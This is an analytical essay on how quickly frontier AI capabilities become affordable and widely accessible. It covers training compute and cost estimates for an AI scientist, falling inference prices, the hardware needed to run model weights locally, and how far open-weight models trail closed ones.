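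The result is extremely sensitive to the human slowdown and to how long the model must fool a judge. The excess error falls so slowly with compute that a model needs about three million times as much compute to fool a judge for ten times as long. Barnett and Besiroglu give a 70% probability that the human slowdown is between about 10 and 290, based on a poll of their colleagues. Across that range, the compute requirement changes by nearly ten orders of magnitude. They call the estimate highly speculative and propose an experiment to measure how quickly people can tell human text from a model's.

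The figure of 10³⁵ is probably too high. An AI scientist does not have to write like a human scientist to give good advice, just as a program can play Go superbly without playing like a human. Human scientists also learn their trade from far less text than any language model. Choussat himself notes that the figure is an upper bound and that a developer could probably reach expert performance well before it.

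But the bound is uncertain and could also be too low. The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text, not on scientific work, and the bound assumes that the law holds for about ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs of 2023. A model might write convincing papers and still give advice that fails in a laboratory.

Barnett's best guess was lower than 10³⁵ FLOP. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, he put his central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP and a reasonable hard upper bound at about 10⁴⁰. In a later discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he centred his estimate near 10³², with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

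### Checking the cost

The essay's prices do not follow from 10³⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's model assumes that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, which matches its estimates for GPT-4's final training run. At that price, 10³⁵ FLOP would have cost $250 quadrillion, about 2,000 times the world's yearly output.

Choussat also puts the limits of future progress at about 250x for hardware and 10,000x for algorithms. Even if developers reached both limits, the cost would fall only 2.5 million-fold, to $100 billion, which is over 10,000 times the single-digit millions he predicts.

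Most of the difference comes from two features of Epoch AI's model that the essay leaves out. The model applies the 250x limit only to gains from specialising chips for AI, and general chip improvements come on top of that. It also converts the compute requirement from an upper bound to a central estimate by multiplying the bound's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This lowers the requirement from 10³⁵ to 10³²·¹ FLOP, which is about 700 times less and close to Barnett's own estimate.

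The table shows what each requirement would cost if effective compute per dollar tripled every year from 2023.

| Year | Cost at 10³⁵ FLOP | Cost at 10³²·¹ FLOP | What Choussat describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $13 trillion | $18 billion | A frontier laboratory can afford the run (early 2030s) |
| 2035 | $470 billion | $650 million | A start-up trains an AI biologist with $110 million |
| 2039 | $5.8 billion | $8 million | The run costs single-digit millions (end of the 2030s) |

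His dates fit the lower requirement well, except for the start-up, which would have to wait until about 2037. He probably took the dates from a version of the model that already used the lower requirement, then described the result as the cost of 10³⁵ FLOP.

The $8 million for 2039 still depends on chips improving by much more than 250x overall. Tripling every year for sixteen years gives a 43 million-fold gain, 17 times what the essay's two limits allow together. If those limits covered all progress, the cost would never fall below about $140 million, and only companies and states could train an AI scientist. Epoch AI is more optimistic about algorithms too, and its median estimate of their limit is about 160,000x.

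The mistake affects when an AI scientist first appears much more than how long it then stays expensive. If the requirement is 700 times higher, every date in the table is about six years later, including the date when a laboratory can first pay $18 billion. The cost still takes seven years to fall from $18 billion to $8 million, unless progress reaches its limits first. The same fall takes 5.5 years if progress is 4x a year instead of 3x, and 3.7 years if it is 8x.

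The date when a frontier capability first arrives is far less certain than how long it then takes to become widely accessible. With its default settings, Epoch AI's model gives a median of 2029 and an 80% range of 2025 to 2084 for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI does not present these dates as its overall view.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some default settings with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October 2022. Most of the resulting change came from different expectations about algorithmic progress and spending growth. Algorithmic progress is also the largest part of r, so disagreement about it affects both the date of arrival and the wait that follows.

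### Does everyone have to train their own model?

The main objection to these forecasts is that the waiting-time formula assumes every actor must train its own model. Choussat accepts the objection, and much of his essay is about theft, which lets people get a model without paying for a training run. In his story of the 2035 start-up, hackers steal the AI biologist's weights and sell them, and one of the buyers eventually publishes them.

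Once actors can copy a model instead of training their own, the poorest actor's wait depends on other developers' budgets. Suppose a model with a given capability first costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls 4x a year. A criminal group with $100,000 would wait 6.6 years to train its own. A company with $100 million could train one after 1.7 years, and if it publishes the weights, the group can download the model the same day.

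Sometimes a model becomes widely accessible before the cost of training it falls. Under the formula, a developer with $1 million would have to wait 3.3 years to train a $100 million model such as GPT-4. But Meta published the comparable Llama 3.1-405B only sixteen months after GPT-4's release. At $2 per chip-hour, Meta's training run cost about $62 million, at least as much as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's final run. Other people got a model of this standard because Meta paid for the training and gave the model away.

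*Is the cat out of the bag* puts less weight on copying. It treats theft and borrowed insights as speeding up the spread of powerful AI but not as necessary for it, because computing gets cheaper and AI techniques are usually simple once discovered. That is plausible for companies and states that can pay for engineers as well as chips, but much less so for a criminal group with $100,000, which is likely to get such a model only if somebody else releases it or fails to protect it.

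Falling training costs still matter to people who rely on other developers' weights, because lower costs increase the number of developers who might release their weights or fail to secure them. A wait of five to ten years is realistic only if all of those developers keep their weights private and secure for that long.

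## How the price of using a given capability falls

Most people use frontier capabilities through hosted access, so the price that matters to them is the price of inference. In the most useful recent estimates, this price falls 5x to 13x a year for a fixed level of performance. That is somewhat faster than the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which falls 4x to 8x a year. Other published estimates range from under 2x to 900x a year, largely because researchers have measured different prices.

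### How providers charge

Providers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model produces (output), and quote both prices in dollars per million. OpenAI's rule of thumb, cited by the investment firm BOND, is that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so a million tokens is about as much text as seven or eight novels. GPT-4 originally cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. To combine the two prices, researchers often assume that customers send three tokens for every one they receive, which gives GPT-4 a blended price of (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens.

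What a customer pays for a task also depends on how many tokens the task takes:

cost of a task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

At GPT-4's original prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost 6 cents. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering, might cost a tenth as much per output token but produce fifty times as many tokens. Its output would cost five times as much as GPT-4's.

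### What GPT-4's level costs now

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each benchmark, the researchers chose a threshold, such as GPT-4's score, and selected each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall.

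The table shows the cheapest model that Epoch AI found at GPT-4's level on four of the benchmarks. All prices are blended, and each fall is measured from GPT-4's price of $37.50 in March 2023.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it | Price per million tokens | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | about 210x |
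| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 33% | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | about 310x |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | about 375x |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 1,186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | about 540x |

The price fell unevenly. On GPQA Diamond, the lowest price for matching GPT-4's score was still $15 in November 2023. It dropped to $6 in February 2024, 50 cents in March and 13 cents in May, then fell only one more cent by December. The first and last prices in the data imply a fall of 27x a year. Epoch AI's fitted line gives 40x because it starts above the actual price, at $53, and ends below it, at 8 cents.

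Tokens at GPT-4's level do not seem to have become much cheaper since 2024. According to Live in the Future, a little-known technology site, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano cost 40 cents per million output tokens in early 2026 and beat GPT-4 on every published benchmark. The claim is plausible, since gpt-oss-20b, another small OpenAI model, had already passed GPT-4 on the ECI. Even if input were free, GPT-5 nano's blended price would be 10 cents per million tokens, which is no lower than the best prices of 2024. A buyer in late 2026 should therefore expect to pay about 10 cents per million tokens, or perhaps less, for a model that is probably better than GPT-4. GPT-4's launch price was a few hundred times higher.

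### Why the estimates differ so much

Across all its benchmarks and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Excluding prices from before January 2024 raised the median to 200x. These figures are fragile because Epoch AI included trends based on as few as four prices. The steepest trend, close to 900x a year, is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That annual rate is extrapolated from seven months of data, during which the price fell about sixtyfold, from $7.50 to 12 cents.

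Epoch AI also left reasoning models out of this analysis, since their price per token would make them look cheaper than they are. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the problem by pricing a whole benchmark run. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest token prices on old copies of Artificial Analysis's website, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

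ln(cost) = c + m × ln(s / (1 − s)) + g × t

where s is the score as a fraction, t is time in years, and c, m and g are constants. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−g) each year. The result was 5.3x for GPQA Diamond and 11.7x for a set of competition mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, it was 4.7x, but with only 13 prices the 90% interval runs from a rise of about 1.5x to a fall of 32x. Those data say almost nothing about how fast programming gets cheaper.

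How fast the price falls also depends heavily on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond scores into bands, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x in the lowest. They suggest that developers of more capable models may have gained more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Another likely reason is that models reached the low scores long ago, so most of the price drop at that level happened before the data begin.

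*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, provides the best evidence that age matters. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates that costs have fallen 13x a year since 2023. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Roodman counts the tokens a model needs. Roodman also considers different reasoning settings and token limits for the same model, because the cheapest way to reach a score may be to run a good model with little reasoning.

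Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reports that the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than eighteen months. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could achieve that score for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna later did as well for $0.0004 a question. At GPT-4's launch price, $0.0004 would have bought about five words of output.

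Roodman and Bye report that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75x a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If the rate slows smoothly between those two points, a task that costs $100 on a new model would cost roughly 30 to 45 cents two years later. At the 4.7x rate, another tenfold fall would take about a year and a half.

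By contrast, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a fall of only 40% a year, or 1.7x, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu built the kind of price index that economists use for computers, which also improve while their prices change. The index combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score estimated from many benchmarks, and uses the formula

ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + d(month)

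where d(month) captures how prices change when capability stays the same. Looking only at models that stayed on sale, Zhu found a fall of just 7% a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so the price of a given capability falls in steps. February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, account for half of the total. Between January and July 2026, the index did not fall at all.

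Zhu's rate is lower partly because it averages over models on sale at every level, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest or most efficient ones. For 56 models with known usage in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell much faster, by about 7x a year, or about 22x when weighted by popularity. Averaging explains only part of the difference, since even the lowest price of any model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6x a year. A model of median capability was probably already cheap by then, as models at GPT-4's level had been since the previous spring.

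*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell similarly slowly within parts of the market. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9x fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6x per year).

Some of the apparent fall in price may come from models trained on the test questions. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Excluding those six reduces the estimated fall from 40% a year to 29%, and the interval around the lower estimate includes zero.

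Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. This does not contradict the 13x figure, because Zhu had token counts from only one date, in summer 2026, and had to assume that they applied to every earlier month. The series also included only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

The table lists the main estimates. The last column shows how long the price would take to fall a hundredfold if each rate stayed constant.

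| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score, cheapest model | 2021 to early 2025 | 50x (median) | 1.2 years |
| Roodman | Cost per question at a fixed score, cheapest way to reach it | 2023 to 2026 | 13x | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score, most efficient models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x | 2 to 3 years |
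| Zhu | Posted price per token at a fixed capability, market average | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x | 9 years |

Roodman's estimate is the most relevant for someone waiting to afford a new capability, because it follows the cheapest option and counts tokens. Zhu's is more useful for measuring inflation. The nine years in the last row do not support a forecast of five to ten years, because a buyer can choose the cheapest suitable model instead of paying the market average.

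Even Roodman's estimate covers only tests with answers that a computer can check. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work also involves repeated attempts, software to support the model, and people who check the result. The reader guessed that the total cost therefore falls much more slowly than 13x a year. That seems right for a business that has to trust the output. If a person's time costs $20 per task and the model costs $1, making the model free saves less than 5%. The objection is weaker where failure has few consequences and success is easy to recognise, as when a criminal tests whether an attack works.

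### Discounts, margins and subsidies

What customers pay can differ from posted prices. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026). That is a 41% fall in half a year, and Zhu's index of posted prices was flat for several of those months. But Ramp's figure does not hold quality constant. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so part of the saving came from customers choosing cheaper models.

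A price can also fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit or a loss. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, and that prices would have fallen less without this subsidy. If so, some of today's prices could rise again when the subsidy ends.

Open-weight models offer a partial check on how much of the fall in prices comes from shrinking margins. Any cloud company can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z listed competition between hosts among the reasons for falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, fell 4.6x a year with open-weight models and 5.3x with all models. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 4.7x and 11.7x. Shrinking margins therefore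 explain little of the fall on science questions but could explain much more of it on mathematics, though the intervals are wide.

After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a price fall of about 3x a year to better algorithms. So most of the fall in price comes from models becoming cheaper to run. Even if every subsidy ended, GPT-4-level capability would still be far cheaper than it was in 2023.

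### The newest models cost more to run

The price of the best available performance, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year, even as tokens generally became cheaper. Newer models are often larger, and they do much more reasoning before they answer. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computing, that score costs ten times what the old one did. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

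Progress depends on this extra spending more in some subjects than in others. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of the run was held constant. Scores in mathematics and programming still improved nearly as fast as they did without that limit, which suggests that better training accounts for most of the gains in those subjects.

AI bills can rise without AI becoming poor value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. For tasks of the length that a frontier model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen. That will reassure an employer, but it doesn't help an individual with a fixed budget, who would still pay $300 for work that would cost $10,000 if a person did it.

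As with training, a rising starting price lengthens the wait for people on small budgets. If the price of using each new capability falls 13x per year once it appears, the wait grows by about 0.4 years each year when the starting price rises 3x a year, and by about 1.1 years when it rises 18x. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. Asking a hosted frontier model a short question is cheap today, but hosted access may not stay cheap for the long tasks that only the newest models can complete.

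### Cheap access is not a copy

A low price lets more people use a model, but it doesn't mean they can get their own copy. The cheapest model to match GPT-4 on the general knowledge test was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose weights Google has not published. On the science test it was Phi 4, which Microsoft released for anyone to download. Their prices were similar, at 18 and 12 cents per million tokens, but only Phi 4 has proliferated, because Google can still refuse a customer or retire its model.

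Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is reasonable as a point about business, since a customer who can buy good answers from OpenAI for a fraction of a cent has little financial reason to switch. But lower prices for frontier models don't address other reasons for wanting an open-weight model. Criminals may want one because no provider can see what they do with it, and a government may want one that a foreign company cannot switch off.

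Cheap hosted access removes one obstacle to misuse. At $0.0004 a question, a million questions cost $400, which almost any criminal group can afford. When making many attempts was expensive, the price limited misuse even if the provider failed to notice it. Now, at least for capabilities that are a year or two old, limiting misuse depends almost entirely on the provider's own checks.

If one host of an open-weight model refuses a customer, the customer can go to another. Hosts compete, so their prices are a rough guide to the cost of the computing needed to run a private copy. Someone who runs a copy alone will usually pay more per token, because a host spreads the cost of its chips over many customers.

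## What it takes to run a copy of a model

A model's total number of weights determines how much memory a machine needs to run it, and the number of weights it uses for each token largely determines how fast it runs. A $2,500 graphics card can run a model that scores about as well on tests as the best model from six to twelve months earlier. The largest open-weight models need tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment, and the largest closed models would probably need a hundred AI chips or more.

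### Memory and speed

The memory needed for the weights is a simple product:

memory = total weights × bytes per weight

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so that they take up less space. tspi.at's *Colibri* (2026) gives these sizes for a model with 744 billion weights: 1.49 TB at 16 bits, 744 GB at 8 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits. The real 4-bit file is slightly larger, at 384 GB, partly because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per weight.

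Rounding reduces a model's quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss from 4-bit rounding at 1 to 3 points on Artificial Analysis's index, on which the best laptop models scored 46 or 47 in May 2026. Rounding can go below 4 bits if the most sensitive parts of the model stay at 8 bits. A volunteer used this method to shrink DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, to 81 GB, an average of about 2.3 bits per weight.

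The machine also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them as it writes. For a model that fits on a gaming card, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens and about 16 GB at 20,000.

Speed depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read the weights. To produce one token, it has to read every weight that the token uses, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. So

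tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (weights used per token × bytes per weight)

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read each second. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every weight. A dense model with 70 billion weights reads about 40 GB per token at 4 bits. On a 2024 MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 GB a second, it cannot exceed 14 tokens a second, and in practice it manages 8 to 12.

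A mixture-of-experts model runs much faster than other models of its size, because a small part of it, the router, picks only a few blocks of weights (the experts) for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, and it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. All 117 billion still have to be in memory, because the router may pick different experts for the next token.

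*Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* compares two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one home machine. The dense model, which uses all 27 billion of its weights for each token, produced about 4.5 tokens a second. The other has 35 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token, and it produced 35 to 40 tokens a second.

People whose computers lack the memory to hold a model can still run it more slowly from disk. The workstation that tspi.at describes had only 20 GB of memory, about a nineteenth of the size of the 744-billion-weight model, so most of the weights had to stay on disk. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports that the same program runs a 1.5 TB model with only 25 GB of memory, but slowly. If a model uses 42 billion weights per token at 4 bits each, and the disk reads 7 GB a second, each token takes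 three seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes 50 minutes. A hobbyist with one question may accept that wait, but an AI agent that works through hundreds of thousands of tokens would need more than a week.

### A laptop, a server and a cluster

The table works through three sizes. "Accelerator" here means an AI chip with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100.

| Model | Memory for weights | Machine | Rough price to buy | Rough price to rent |
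|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights at 4 bits | 16 GB | Laptop or gaming card with 32 GB | Under $2,500 for the card | $2 to $4 an hour for one accelerator |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | Server with 8 accelerators | $240,000 for the chips | $16 to $32 an hour |
| 10 trillion weights at 8 bits | 10 TB | Cluster of 125 accelerators | $3.8 million for the chips | $250 to $500 an hour |

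The card's price dates from August 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026, and the table assumes $30,000 per chip. The rental prices assume $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The 125 accelerators hold only the weights, so a working cluster would need a few more for the KV cache.

A server-sized model can now run on desktop computers. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion per token, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. Meta adapted it for Apple's desktop computers, whose graphics processors can use all of the machine's memory. The model needs 1 TB of memory, which four 256 GB Mac Studios provide for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). At 4-bit precision, the weights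 would take about 440 GB and might fit on a single 512 GB machine.

People who could never buy the chips can still rent even the larger sizes. A criminal group could rent the eight-chip server for $400 to $800 a day. The cluster would cost $6,000 to $12,000 a day, or $2 million to $4 million a year. Many criminal groups could pay for a few days of that, but few could pay for a year.

### How soon frontier performance fits on a gaming card

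In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long frontier performance takes to reach a single consumer graphics card. The researchers first calculated the largest model that would fit at 4 bits, allowing 0.54 bytes per weight plus the KV cache and some space for other software. The limit was about 28 billion weights for Nvidia's RTX 4090 (24 GB) and 40 billion for the RTX 5090 (32 GB). They then took the best open-weight models below those limits and fitted a straight line to their scores over time. They did the same for the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

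The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test), 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On LM Arena, the small models were improving by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

A card's owner would probably experience a longer lag than this. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned to the tests. Most of the small models' scores came from Artificial Analysis, which tests hosted models at full precision, while the card can hold only a rounded copy. The size limits also assume 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output. At that length, the KV cache would leave room on an RTX 5090 for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion, which rules out several of the best models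 in the data unless the user also compresses the cache.

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, lists no newer measurement for consumer hardware up to the end of October 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models on any hardware had trailed the frontier by about four months in early 2026.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. The best model's score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but nothing suggests that a score of 20 means twice the intelligence of a score of 10. Comparing model sizes is more informative. The October 2025 leader, gpt-oss-120b, took up 63 GB. By April 2026, Qwen3.6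 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB, small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

Such scores can overstate a small model's abilities. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, disputes the popular claim that Qwen models of this size are close to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Ellis runs a small software company and bought a professional graphics card for it, which paid for itself within two or three months. But he still doesn't trust the model to work unsupervised, because it gets stuck in loops and makes things up, especially when quantized to fit a consumer card. This is one company's experience, though Ellis has no obvious reason to criticize the models unfairly.

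### A laptop as good as Claude Fable 5

An ordinary laptop has less memory than a gaming PC with a top graphics card. In June 2026, Saagar Pateder projected in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that a device with 16 GB of memory would run a model that matches Claude Fable 5's benchmark scores by early 2029. Such a device costs about $1,000 today. Pateder expects equal performance in real use 6 to 12 months later, in late 2029 or early 2030. The projection assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks and that laptops don't improve.

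*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, while the best open-weight model of any size, GLM-5.2, scored 51. A 16 GB machine today can run only much weaker models. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) recommends the smallest of three Gemma 4 models from Google for such a machine. With reasoning turned on, the model passed 82 of 87 routine checks, such as extracting data and writing short functions. It also answered 9 of 12 arithmetic and logic questions correctly, but completed only 3 of 6 tasks that involved writing text-search patterns.

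One test of the projection is how long it took to get GPT-4's capabilities onto a laptop. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b 29 months after GPT-4. Its roughly 22 billion weights take up about 12 GB at 4 bits, so they barely fit on a 16 GB laptop. If Fable 5's level took equally long, it would reach such a laptop in November 2028, close to Pateder's date. gpt-oss-20b is better than GPT-4, so a model at GPT-4's level could probably fit on a laptop in less than 29 months.

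But Fable 5 may have to shrink more. Epoch AI's data put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. By that estimate, gpt-oss-20b outperformed GPT-4 with about an eightieth as many weights, a reduction of about 6x a year. If Fable 5 has 8 trillion weights, a plausible guess for a model of its class, an equivalent with 22 billion would need a 360-fold reduction. At that rate, it would take until about August 2029.

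Epoch AI's measured lag suggests an earlier date. A model at Fable 5's level would fit on a 32 GB card between December 2026 and June 2027. If models kept shrinking at the same rate, the memory needed would halve in about five more months, so a 16 GB laptop could run one before the end of 2027. Ahmad Osman's forecast is more cautious. He expects a model as good as GLM-5.2, which is well below Fable 5, to fit on a 32 GB card within roughly 18 months, and calls this estimate conservative (AI Engineer, 2026).

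Early 2029 is therefore a reasonable projection for benchmark scores, though models could easily reach them a year earlier. The projection is less reliable for real work, because the extra 6 to 12 months is Pateder's guess and Ellis's experience suggests that small models can fall short in ways that benchmarks don't show. Small models also store fewer facts, though search tools can partly make up for that.

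### When the model itself is very large

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and some commentators feared what would happen once an open-weight model could do the same. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert replied that most people could not run such a model even if they had its weights.

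By outside estimates, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had 3 to 5 trillion weights. The largest open-weight models had about 1 trillion. Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as Opus, and Lambert guessed that it was about twice as large and less efficient to run. He estimated that a model with 8 trillion weights would need on the order of 100 H100s, at about $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. Users would also need good software to give the model tools. He concluded that public weights would strengthen the best attackers but would not give every teenager the same power.

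Lambert warned readers not to treat his sizes and prices as ground truth, and Anthropic has not published the real ones, but his arithmetic is correct. At 8 bits per weight, 8 trillion weights take up 8 TB, which fills exactly 100 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits, the weights would fit on 50 accelerators, and the rent would fall to about $5,000 a day.

The need for a cluster would stop a teenager but not a well-funded criminal group, which could rent one for a few days. However, a cloud company can check who wants to rent a hundred accelerators more easily than anyone can check who buys a laptop. Many users wouldn't need their own cluster, because hosting services such as Groq and OpenRouter could offer a larger open-weight model, as they already offer Muse Spark Open to people who don't own the Macs needed to run it.

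An attacker might not need a model that large, either. Laptops now run models that outperform GPT-4 and are much smaller. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had argued that models on the scale of GPT-4 could never run on laptops, even after five more years of hardware progress, and no laptop can hold GPT-4's presumed 1.8 trillion weights. Lambert himself expects open-weight models to stay fairly close to the frontier in narrow areas such as programming, where public code provides much of the training data. He guesses that most of Mythos's hacking ability comes from its skill at programming.

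If the number of weights needed for the same capability fell 6x a year, a model with 8 trillion weights would have an equivalent with 1 trillion after a little over a year and one with 32 billion after about three years. The attacker would then need only a gaming card to run it, provided a developer had trained the smaller model and its weights had become public.

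## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Anyone who wants a private copy of a capable model but cannot train one has to wait for suitable weights to become public. By most measurements in 2026, the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The lag varies by test, and in the summer of 2026 open models were still far behind at the hardest kind of hacking. It also depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, that choose to publish their weights.

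### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers pick a score on some test, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and compare the dates:

lag = date when an open-weight model first reached the score − date when a closed model first reached it

This works only for scores that open models have already reached. To get a current figure, researchers take the best open model available today and ask how long ago the best closed model reached that level. The answer describes a gap that open models have just closed, and they may need more or less time to match today's closed models. The figure also grows by a month for every month without a better open model, then drops when one is released.

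GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, shows how much the measured lag depends on the test. The table combines a comparison by yaroslavvb on Artificial Analysis's general index with two government studies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of hacking ability, in July 2026.

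| Test | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

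Estimates of the lag vary even more between individual benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the public set of science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. By that test, the lag was ten weeks at most. But the leading models all score above 90% on it, which leaves little room for their scores to differ, so any lag looks short.

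The result is very different on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI keeps private, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which was over four months old. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have meant a lag of two months or less.

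### Earlier lags

Lags used to be longer, though they varied a lot. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues tabulated the "time to proliferate" of earlier AI systems and found that one to two years was common. The lags in the well-known cases below range from four months to two years.

| Closed model | First comparable model with available weights | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, a copy by two graduate students, August 2019 | 6 months |
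| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, which Meta gave to researchers on request, May 2022 | 24 months |
| DALL-E 2 (images), April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

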